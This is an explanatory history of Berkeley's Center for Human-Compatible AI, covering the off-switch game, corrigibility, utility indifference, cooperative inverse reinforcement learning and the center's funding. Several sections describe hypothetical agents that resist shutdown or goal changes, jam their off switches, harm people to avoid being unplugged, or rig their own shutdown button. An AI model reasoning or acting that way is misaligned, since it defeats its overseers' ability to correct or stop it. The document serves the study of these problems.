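# The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Off-Switch Game: A Research Line from 2016 to 2026

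## The shutdown problem before 2016

The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. That year, he and three colleagues published the off-switch game, a small mathematical model in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. The model was a response to an argument that had circulated since about 2008, that a capable enough machine will resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it can't achieve anything while it is off.

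*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". How hard that would be depends on what the machine does when someone tries to turn it off.

### Why a fixed goal is a reason to stay switched on

The argument relies on expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their numbers, weighted by probability. An expected utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. In this literature, saying that a machine "prefers" or "wants" something need only mean that it chooses actions this way.

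Suppose a robot scores 10 for delivering a coffee and 0 for failing to, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it stops to jam the switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee, but the coffee will be colder and score only 9. Because 9 is more than 8, the robot jams the switch, even though its score places no value on survival itself. Once it has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to avoid shutdown.

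In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show tendencies of this kind. He called them drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His usual example was a chess robot. A later version of the argument, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), starts from roboticists' assurance to nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the robot. If the robot's utility function counts games won, a future in which it is unplugged scores very low, so preventing that future becomes a subgoal. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, permanently stopping the roboticist also becomes a subgoal, and a utility function that covers only chess includes no penalty for murder.

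Russell made the same point in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), where he wrote that a robot whose only directive was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit him with the shorter version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

To explain why a machine would maximize expected utility, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, relies on a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximizes some expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy and ending up no better off by his own standards. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find such faults in themselves and remove them, but this is a forecast about how machines will develop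 and does not follow from the theorem.

The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal. If someone rewrites the chess robot's utility function so that it also values checkers, the robot will play less chess, which is a loss under its current function. So a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to resist repair as well as shutdown, even if it can work out that its makers intended something else.

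Many people found this argument unconvincing. Some held that a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown unless it was programmed with an instinct for self-preservation, an objection the coffee calculation directly addresses. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) collects other doubts, including the view that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade benefit them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that the case had so far been purely philosophical, and they built a formal model to strengthen it. In the model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trade than it would by force. But the theorems are mainly about seizing resources, so they support the claim about off switches only indirectly, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares stand by them only to the extent that such simple models apply to reality.

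A skeptic's better reply is that real machines may not resemble the agent in the calculation. A program that never considers its off switch won't try to disable it. The people who took the problem most seriously accepted this for simple systems, but expected the problem to arise once a machine had enough autonomy and general intelligence to think of interfering.

### Corrigibility

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the name "corrigible" to an agent that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". Their paper, *Corrigibility* (2015), sets four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair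 safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A machine that would obey a stop command still does not meet the definition if it has talked its operators out of ever giving one.

Soares and colleagues thought the obvious remedy, adding penalties to the utility function for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, was unsatisfactory. A penalty leaves the underlying incentive in place and rewards the agent for finding ways to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent in which the incentive never arises.

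To get something they could calculate, they shrank the question to a single button. In this shutdown problem the agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent then takes a final action. The task is to write a utility function with these properties:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
- The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
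- Any further agents it builds obey shutdown commands too.
- In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

Researchers studied the shutdown button as a simplified version of the larger problem and did not expect to install one on a real machine. They did not solve even the simplified version.

### Utility indifference

Let N be the programmers' utility function for ordinary work, and let S be a second function that rewards shutting down. The simplest design scores the agent by N if nobody presses the shutdown button and by S if somebody does. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10. If shutting down scores 0, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down scores 20, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. Both incentives disappear only if shutting down scores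 exactly 10, but the value of ordinary work can change. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, ordinary work becomes worth much more than 10, and the agent again gains by preventing a shutdown.

Utility indifference, which adapts a technique of Armstrong's, keeps the balance automatically. It adds a correction to the shutdown score, recalculated for every action *a* the agent might take first:

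correction(*a*) = expected N if nobody presses, given *a* − expected S if somebody presses, given *a*

The correction adds the value the agent would have gained by carrying on and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Both outcomes then have the same expected value, so the probability of a button press no longer affects the calculation. Soares and colleagues describe a case that shows both the method's merit and its main defect, in which an agent writes software for heavy construction machinery. The numbers here are invented.

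| What the agent does first | N if nobody presses | S if somebody presses | Correction | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes software that halts the machines on a shutdown command | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Does the same, but first blocks the button | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Leaves out the halting code to save time | 11 | −100 | 111 | 11 |

Blocking the button takes effort and gains nothing, so the agent leaves it alone, as the method was designed to ensure. But the agent also leaves out the halting code. Machinery that keeps running after a shutdown command is a disaster under S, scored at −100, but the correction grows by exactly enough to cancel that loss. In general, the agent will give up its ability to shut down properly for any saving in ordinary work, however small the saving and however large the loss under S.

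Another fault is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Expected N given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent expects 10 with the arm and 5 without it, so it builds the arm, although the chance of heads has not changed. By the same logic, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads. In a richer setting, an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to destructive acts whenever things go badly, to make sure that somebody presses it.

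Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The missing halting code looked harder to fix, because it comes from the balancing itself. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids it, but produces an agent that acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and takes bad gambles. All of this also assumes that somebody can write down S. For example, it isn't clear whether a robot halfway through constructing a building should stop its cranes at once, which may endanger bystanders, or spend days taking the structure down.

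Even when the method works as intended, it produces a tie. If blocking the button carried no penalty in the example above, it would score 10, the same as leaving the button alone. Any penalty-free way of making a press more likely would also score 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that, at best, the robot becomes indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. It therefore has no positive reason to keep the switch working.

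### Decision processes, beliefs and inverse reinforcement learning

The Berkeley papers describe the problem in the standard language of sequential decisions, that of the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens at each step. For the coffee robot, a state might record where the robot is and whether it is holding a cup. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that affects what comes next. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

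An agent in an MDP always sees the state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it gets only observations, which are clues to the state. It has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The belief before an observation is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent prior that the café is open, and that the lights are on 90 percent of the time when it is open and 30 percent of the time when it is closed. Before the robot looks, the probability is 0.45 that the café is open with the lights on and 0.15 that it is closed with the lights on. If the robot sees lights, the posterior for "open" is therefore 0.45 out of 0.60, or 75 percent. In a POMDP, an action such as walking over to try the door can be worth taking purely for what it reveals.

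Researchers also studied interruption in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns a good policy from experience of rewards. In a 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong aimed to keep human interruptions from distorting what an agent learns.

Russell had been working since about 2000 on the reverse problem, inferring a reward from behavior. In the abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" and name two uses, teaching a machine by example and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. They characterize all the reward functions under which the observed policy would be optimal, then derive three algorithms. Behavior alone seldom determines the reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy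 optimal, so it fits any observed behavior.

Calling human behavior "optimal" makes a strong assumption about people. In 2016, Russell himself described a robot that learns how much humans value coffee by watching a typical morning routine. He added that humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values.

Inverse reinforcement learning does not by itself address the shutdown problem. If an engineer infers a reward function from someone's behavior and installs it in a robot as a fixed goal, the robot has the same reason to protect its off switch as one whose goal the engineer wrote by hand. In an ordinary MDP, telling the robot that the goal may be wrong does not help either. Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent chance that a delivered coffee is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −5. The average is 4, and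 the robot will act exactly as if it were certain of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this equivalence assumes the robot can never learn more about the reward.

Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about utility but set it aside. They gave the example of an agent told to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, whatever that turns out to involve. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. They wanted a system that understands that it may be flawed, but wrote that they were not close to formalizing one. In their model, the programmers distrust N, their first attempt at describing their goals, but the agent maximizes the function they build from N without any such doubt. The Berkeley group kept expected utility but dropped the assumption that the machine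 knows its objective.

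## 2016: The Berkeley center and its funding

Russell's group began this work on ordinary research grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, in mid-2016 he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, was also giving him about $1.5 million over ten years. Most of this money was already allocated or soon would be, and Russell did not plan to announce a center without a good deal more.

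In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, with Russell as its leader. It had decided earlier that year to make risks from advanced AI a major priority for 2016. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and the foundation Good Ventures has paid for most of them. Open Philanthropy also published its reasons for the grant, its doubts about the budget and a numerical forecast of how the center would do, which is more than most funders disclose. University staff reviewed that account before publication, so it isn't an outsider's assessment.

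### The founding faculty and their topics

Seven professors joined Russell as co-investigators or collaborators. Six were computer scientists: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. The seventh, Tom Griffiths, was a professor of psychology and cognitive science at Berkeley. His field mattered to the plan because inverse reinforcement learning requires some account of how people make decisions, including bad ones.

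Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the center might take up:

- Value alignment, meaning getting a machine to pursue what people actually value, for example by inverse reinforcement learning from text and video as well as from watching people directly.
- Goals that contain terms such as "health" or "death", which a machine can observe only in part and which nobody has fully defined.
- The structure of human value systems, and what follows from the fact that people are inconsistent and can only think so much before they act.
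- Conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would look like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over the long term.

The list does not include shutdown, and the public announcements had the same emphasis. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described the center's subject as value alignment. Her example was a paper by Russell and others on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a person's goals while working with that person. The off-switch game grew out of this research on learning what people want, rather than from any founding aim to study off switches.

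### The funder's reasons

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to build a research field. It expected a center to make it much easier for curious researchers to discuss and learn about AI safety, and it hoped that more of them would then make a career of it. Researchers already working on the subject might be able to give it more time and do better work. A well-funded center at a major university might also establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning and AI.

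To support this, Open Philanthropy cited its own unfinished study of how new fields form. Its impression was that successful philanthropic efforts to build a field very often included funding new academic centers. This is weak evidence that the Berkeley center would work, because it covers only the successful efforts, and failed ones may have founded centers just as often.

The other reason for the grant was Russell himself, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the field. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was as focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation among his colleagues. It believed that supporting his work was likely to be beneficial in general, so the case for the grant did not depend on any one proposed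 topic.

### The first budget and the forecast

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on. The grant averages about $1.1 million a year, which would cover between 55 and 75 percent of the estimated first-year spending but only about 16 percent of the later annual spending.

Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research, for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result, because the final deadline for proposals was in January 2017, the decision would come at least a few months later, and competition was stiff. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the center a substantial sum soon. It also thought that a long commitment would help Russell recruit,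 presumably because doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers want to know that the money will last.

Open Philanthropy was then experimenting with written forecasts so that it could later check its judgment. For this grant, it forecast a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

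Both conditions had to hold, and even odds seem reasonable given the budget. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so it could not cover spending of $2 million a year for long on its own. The center had to find other donors, or spend the grant early and count on a renewal.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy's page still listed the forecast without an outcome. CHAI appears to have budgeted around $3 million for 2019, which suggests that it met the spending condition by late 2018 or came close. The condition about reputation depends on what the funder's advisors thought at the time, which outsiders can't check. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support at a higher level, which it would have been unlikely to do if its advisors had thought poorly of the center.

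### Who paid for the off-switch paper

The first version of the off-switch paper went online on November 24, 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, which is compiled from public sources. The center was then less than three months old. Three of the paper's four authors, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, belonged to the founding faculty, and the fourth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a doctoral student.

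In their acknowledgments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit several funders:

- CHAI and Open Philanthropy, which they name together.
- The Berkeley Deep Drive Center, a university center for research on automated driving.
- The Future of Life Institute.
- The NSF, through a Career Award, which is a grant for faculty early in their careers, and through a graduate fellowship for Hadfield-Menell.

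"The Off-Switch Game" had both private and public support, but it gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much of the work the new center paid for. The center probably contributed little to the original idea, and at least some of the thinking behind the paper is likely older than the founding grant. When the center opened, Russell told the Future of Life Institute that work the institute had already funded was leading to "some surprising new ideas" about safe AI systems, as Conn reported. CHAI's money may have mattered more later, when the group needed students and staff to develop the idea.

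### Later grants

Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend flexibly on technical and administrative help, so it also paid a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), to work for the center. The two organizations were close from the start. Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, had taken leave to help launch both, and in March 2018 he became CHAI's first research scientist, as Timelines records.

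According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, BERI hired contractors and part-time employees and made them available to the center. It had already helped with web development and events, and it might later provide research engineers, software developers or illustrators. The grant also helped pay BERI's own core staff, who did the hiring and dealt with the center.

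Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* records a further grant in January 2019 to hire machine learning engineers. Professors and students had persuaded Open Philanthropy that the center could make more progress with more engineering support. A theorist can analyze a two-player game with pen and paper, but experiments with learning systems require someone to write and run software.

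The largest grant was the renewal, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates to January 2021, some months before the first five years ended. Open Philanthropy intended the grant to expand research and student training. It revised the amount in April 2024, so older accounts may give a slightly different figure.

| Award date | Paid to | Amount | Purpose | Source |
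|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the center | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors, part-time employees and core staff | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers | Good Ventures |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs | Open Philanthropy |
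| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers for one year, support for CHAI for two | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Research and student training | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster for CHAI and a part-time administrator to help run it | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI interns | Open Philanthropy |

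These grants total about $20.7 million, of which $17.7 million went to the university and $3 million to BERI. The renewal averages about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the yearly average of the founding grant but only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had thought the center could eventually use.

Other donors' recorded gifts were much smaller. CHAI had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the center's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended the center to its members as one of four organizations working to safeguard the long-term future. The center clearly depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, though the exact extent is uncertain because it may have received unpublished gifts.

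Open Philanthropy also supported people from the original group outside the center's budget. It paid the publicity firm Press Shop $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. In February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, it recommended a gift of $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory, which works on AI agents that can act with and around people. It also gave BERI $59,400 for the same laboratory and $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Hadfield-Menell leads. Open Philanthropy lists both grants alongside its 2017 grant to BERI.

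### Faculty, students and workshops

Four years after its launch, the center had its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. In *Progress Report 2020*, Russell (2020) counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. The center also had many undergraduate researchers and interns, and a staff of five. Its funding came mainly from gifts by organizations and individuals.

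CHAI had few employees and many students, so it was closer to a large academic research group than to an independent institute with its own payroll. This suited the funder's purpose of training people, but it also made much of the research depend on students who would graduate and leave.

Twenty-five doctoral students is a respectable number for a subject that few academic groups worked on in 2016. But the number is weaker evidence for Open Philanthropy's theory of field-building than it seems, because some of those students would have worked on AI safety anyway, and others might have joined Russell, Abbeel or Dragan regardless of the center's name.

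The center also tried to reach researchers who had no connection with it. Russell reported that it had aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, so that its ideas would not stay within a small, closed safety community. He believed these papers had helped make AI safety a respectable field, though he was assessing his own center and did not compare its work with what other groups had done over the same years. A more informal effort was the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research that opened to the public in April 2018. According to Timelines, a similar series of emails had circulated inside CHAI before that.

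CHAI held an annual in-person workshop, starting on May 5 and 6, 2017. It planned the second for April 28 and 29, 2018. The seventh took place from June 16 to 18, 2023, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. CHAI's *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2023) lists an opening-day session on alignment in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The numbering is consistent with one workshop every year from 2017 to 2023, including the pandemic years.

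The center planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop, again at Asilomar, from June 4 to 7, 2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) put the discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. CHAI also admitted one presenter for each poster it accepted. The call for posters covered assistance games, language model safety, formal verification, governance and many other topics.

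## 2016: The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues, 2016) described the center's main mathematical model, a game in which a human and a robot share one payoff but only the human knows what it is. The paper went online in June 2016, two months before the center's founding grant, and its acknowledgments list DARPA and the NSF as funders. The same four people wrote the off-switch paper later that year.

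They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, another of Russell's doctoral students, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest kind of "assistance game" and the off-switch game as another example.

### Watching and helping

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to align a robot with a person. The obvious one is that a robot can learn from someone's mornings that coffee has a high reward, and then try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that such a robot would wash its own face and try to drink the coffee, whereas a useful robot would have the coffee ready by the time the person had finished washing. He didn't think anyone would worry much about this flaw. The fix is to give the robot one permanent objective, maximizing the human's reward,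 and to let it learn what that reward is.

The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if nobody were watching. The most efficient way to make a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who wants help in future would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad first cup under guidance. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves no room for this teaching, because the person performs the task as well as possible while the robot only watches.

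### The definition

An assistance game has two players, the human H and the robot R. It extends the Markov decision process by adding a second player and hiding part of the reward from that player. The definition has these parts:

- *S*, the set of possible states of the world.
- *A*<sub>H</sub> and *A*<sub>R</sub>, the actions available to H and to R, which may differ.
- *T*, a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
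- Θ, the set of possible values of a parameter θ (theta), which represents what H wants.
- *r*, a reward function that gives a number for each combination of state, actions and θ.
- *P*<sub>0</sub>, a prior probability for each combination of starting state and θ.
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random draw from *P*<sub>0</sub>, which fixes the first state and θ. Both players know *P*<sub>0</sub> and see the state, but only H sees θ. At each step they see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. R's policy can't use the reward as evidence, because a robot that saw its reward could often work out θ from it. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

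H and R share the same reward, which is based on what H wants, and a better-informed R will earn more of it. This gives H a reason to teach and R a reason to learn, although the reward includes no term for either.

Economists study a similar situation, called the principal–agent problem, in which an employer tries to design incentives for an employee. The employee has her own desires, so her interests can conflict with the employer's even when both know all the facts. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, R has no desires of its own, and everything that goes wrong comes from its ignorance of θ. They argue that this model suits AI because, if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine. That argument holds only if engineers can reliably give a machine the objective they intend.

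The model also assumes that H knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this was "wrong but perhaps useful", and that how wrong it is depends on what θ stands for. If θ is everything that would be good for a person overall, it may well stay fixed, but people do not know it and their behavior is only loosely related to it. If θ is closer to what someone feels like having today, people know it and act on it, but it changes.

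### Reduction to one decision maker

An assistance game is a decentralized POMDP, a problem in which cooperating players see different things. In general, each player has to form beliefs about what the other has seen and believes, and the time that general algorithms need to find the best pair of policies grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is a simpler case because H and R see all the same things except θ, which H learns once, at the start.

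Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into an ordinary POMDP with a single decision maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that H and R both see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator names an action for R and gives H a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. H takes the action listed for her own θ. R knows the rule too, so it can tell from H's action which values of θ have become more likely. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies in the game, and H and R can reproduce any coordinator by each working out what it would say and carrying out their own half.

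The coordinator is uncertain only about θ, so a game with 100 states of the world and 10 values of θ becomes a POMDP with 1,000 hidden states. R therefore never needs to remember the whole history of play. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which R acts only on the current state and its current belief about θ, and H acts on those and θ itself.

NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published four reviews of it. One reviewer called this proof wrong or unclear, objecting that R cannot simulate a coordinator whose instructions include a rule for H. The objection seems mistaken, because R can work out the full instruction and ignore the part addressed to H.

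The reduced problem is still large. If H has 3 actions and θ has 10 possible values, the coordinator can choose from 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 rules to give H at each step, and it can combine each rule with any action for R. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) offered a faster method. The calculation also assumes that H and R can agree on their policies before H learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible with real people, who can't be programmed.

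### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game with one move each to show that H should sometimes teach R. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. H goes first and can make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. R sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

R gets no more evidence after H's move, so, like the uncertain coffee robot, it can do no better than act on an average over the possible values of θ. If R learned from H's choice only that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, it would act as if θ were 1/6. R's uncertainty affects the outcome only through what H does before R acts.

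Suppose first that H chooses whatever is best immediately, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She might make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. R's best response is to make 90 of whichever item she made two of, or 50 of each if she made one of each.

But if R is going to reply in that way, H is really choosing between these totals:

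| H makes | R then makes | Total | Worth to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

The middle row is worth 51 whatever θ is, because 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51. It beats the top row when 92θ < 51, which means θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). It beats the bottom row when 92(1 − θ) < 51, which means θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). Between those limits, H should make one of each.

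At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to H and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. If she made two staples, R would add 90 more, for a total worth 46.92. Making one of each leads to a total worth 51, about 4 more.

R has no reason to change its reply when H starts to play this way. If H makes one of each, R can now infer that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, with an average of 0.5. At that average, 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of either is worth 45. Each player's policy is therefore the best reply to the other's, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The purely expert demonstration is not part of any equilibrium, because H would depart from it once she knew how R would respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstration on purpose.

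The example proves that teaching can raise H's payoff, but the gain is small. H changes her choice for about 11 percent of the possible values of θ, and her average payoff over all values rises from 69 to about 69.3. One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the result depends on H and R having different options. In this example it does, because if both had H's options, or both had R's, H's best immediate choice would already give R all the information it needed.

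### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in a computer simulation that teaching can also be worthwhile when both players have the same moves. A robot starts in the middle of a grid. H steers it for the first half of the simulation while R observes, and R steers it for the second half. Either can move it north, south, east or west. The reward at each square depends on its distance from each of several landmarks, whose positions both players know. θ gives each landmark a weight between −1 and 1, so H may want the robot near some landmarks and away from others.

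R used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes expert demonstration, and then acted on its estimate of θ. The simulated H followed either an expert policy or a teaching policy. Under the expert policy, she took the path with the highest reward. Under the teaching policy, she weighed a path's reward against how well it would inform R. She calculated how much time R would expect a person with her θ to spend near each landmark on average, then chose a path that came close to that pattern while still earning a good reward.

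In one example with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so R learned little more than where the maximum was.

The experiment tried both policies on 500 random values of θ for each number of landmarks. It compared them on three measures, and lower is better on all of them. The main measure was regret, the reward that R lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The other two were the squared error in the estimated reward and the KL divergence between the behavior implied by the estimate and the behavior implied by the true value.

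| Measure | 3 landmarks, expert | 3 landmarks, teacher | 10 landmarks, expert | 10 landmarks, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in implied behavior | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error in reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching cut regret by 98 percent with three landmarks and by 73 percent with ten. With ten, regret fell even though R's estimate of the reward was still nearly as inaccurate as before, so the teacher had mostly corrected the errors that affected R's actions.

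The 2016 paper describes the advantage of teaching as especially large with ten landmarks. The table hardly supports this, since the difference in regret is 11.1 with three landmarks and 11.8 with ten, and teaching helped more with three on the other two measures. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) instead concludes from the same numbers that three landmarks are easier to teach.

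A NIPS reviewer suspected that the expert did badly because R saw only one demonstration. This is plausible, since several demonstrations from different starting points would take the expert through more of the map and probably narrow the difference. Another reviewer complained that the paper had no experiment with real data. The simulation calculates what a person should do when a robot is learning from her, but it doesn't test whether people do it.

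### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

In the navigation experiment, only H adapted. She was teaching, but R still interpreted her path as an expert's. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) analyzed what happens when R expects to be taught, and replaced the perfectly rational H with a model from psychology. Its coauthors included Griffiths, the psychologist among CHAI's founding faculty, who had earlier helped develop a model of how teachers choose examples and how learners interpret them.

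Their H is noisily rational, meaning that she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability that she chooses an action *a* is proportional to exp(β × *Q*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the best result the team can expect after *a*, and β (beta) sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. If she has two options and one is better by 1 point, she picks it 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99 percent of the time at β = 5. If it is better by only 0.1, she picks it 62 percent of the time even at β = 5.

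H teaches R because *Q* depends on R's beliefs. An action that corrects a wrong belief leads to better help later, so it has a higher *Q* and H is more likely to choose it. R then updates its belief by multiplying the old probability of each θ by the probability that an H with that θ would have acted as she did. Fisac and colleagues call this H pedagogic and R pragmatic, after the way a listener works out what a speaker means from what they chose to say.

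This is circular, because the value of an action depends on how R will interpret it, and R's interpretation depends on the action's value under each θ. Fisac and colleagues look for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other, working backward from the last step of the task. They assume that H sees R's action at each step before choosing her own, and that she can infer R's current belief from its behavior. They count any errors in that inference as part of the noise.

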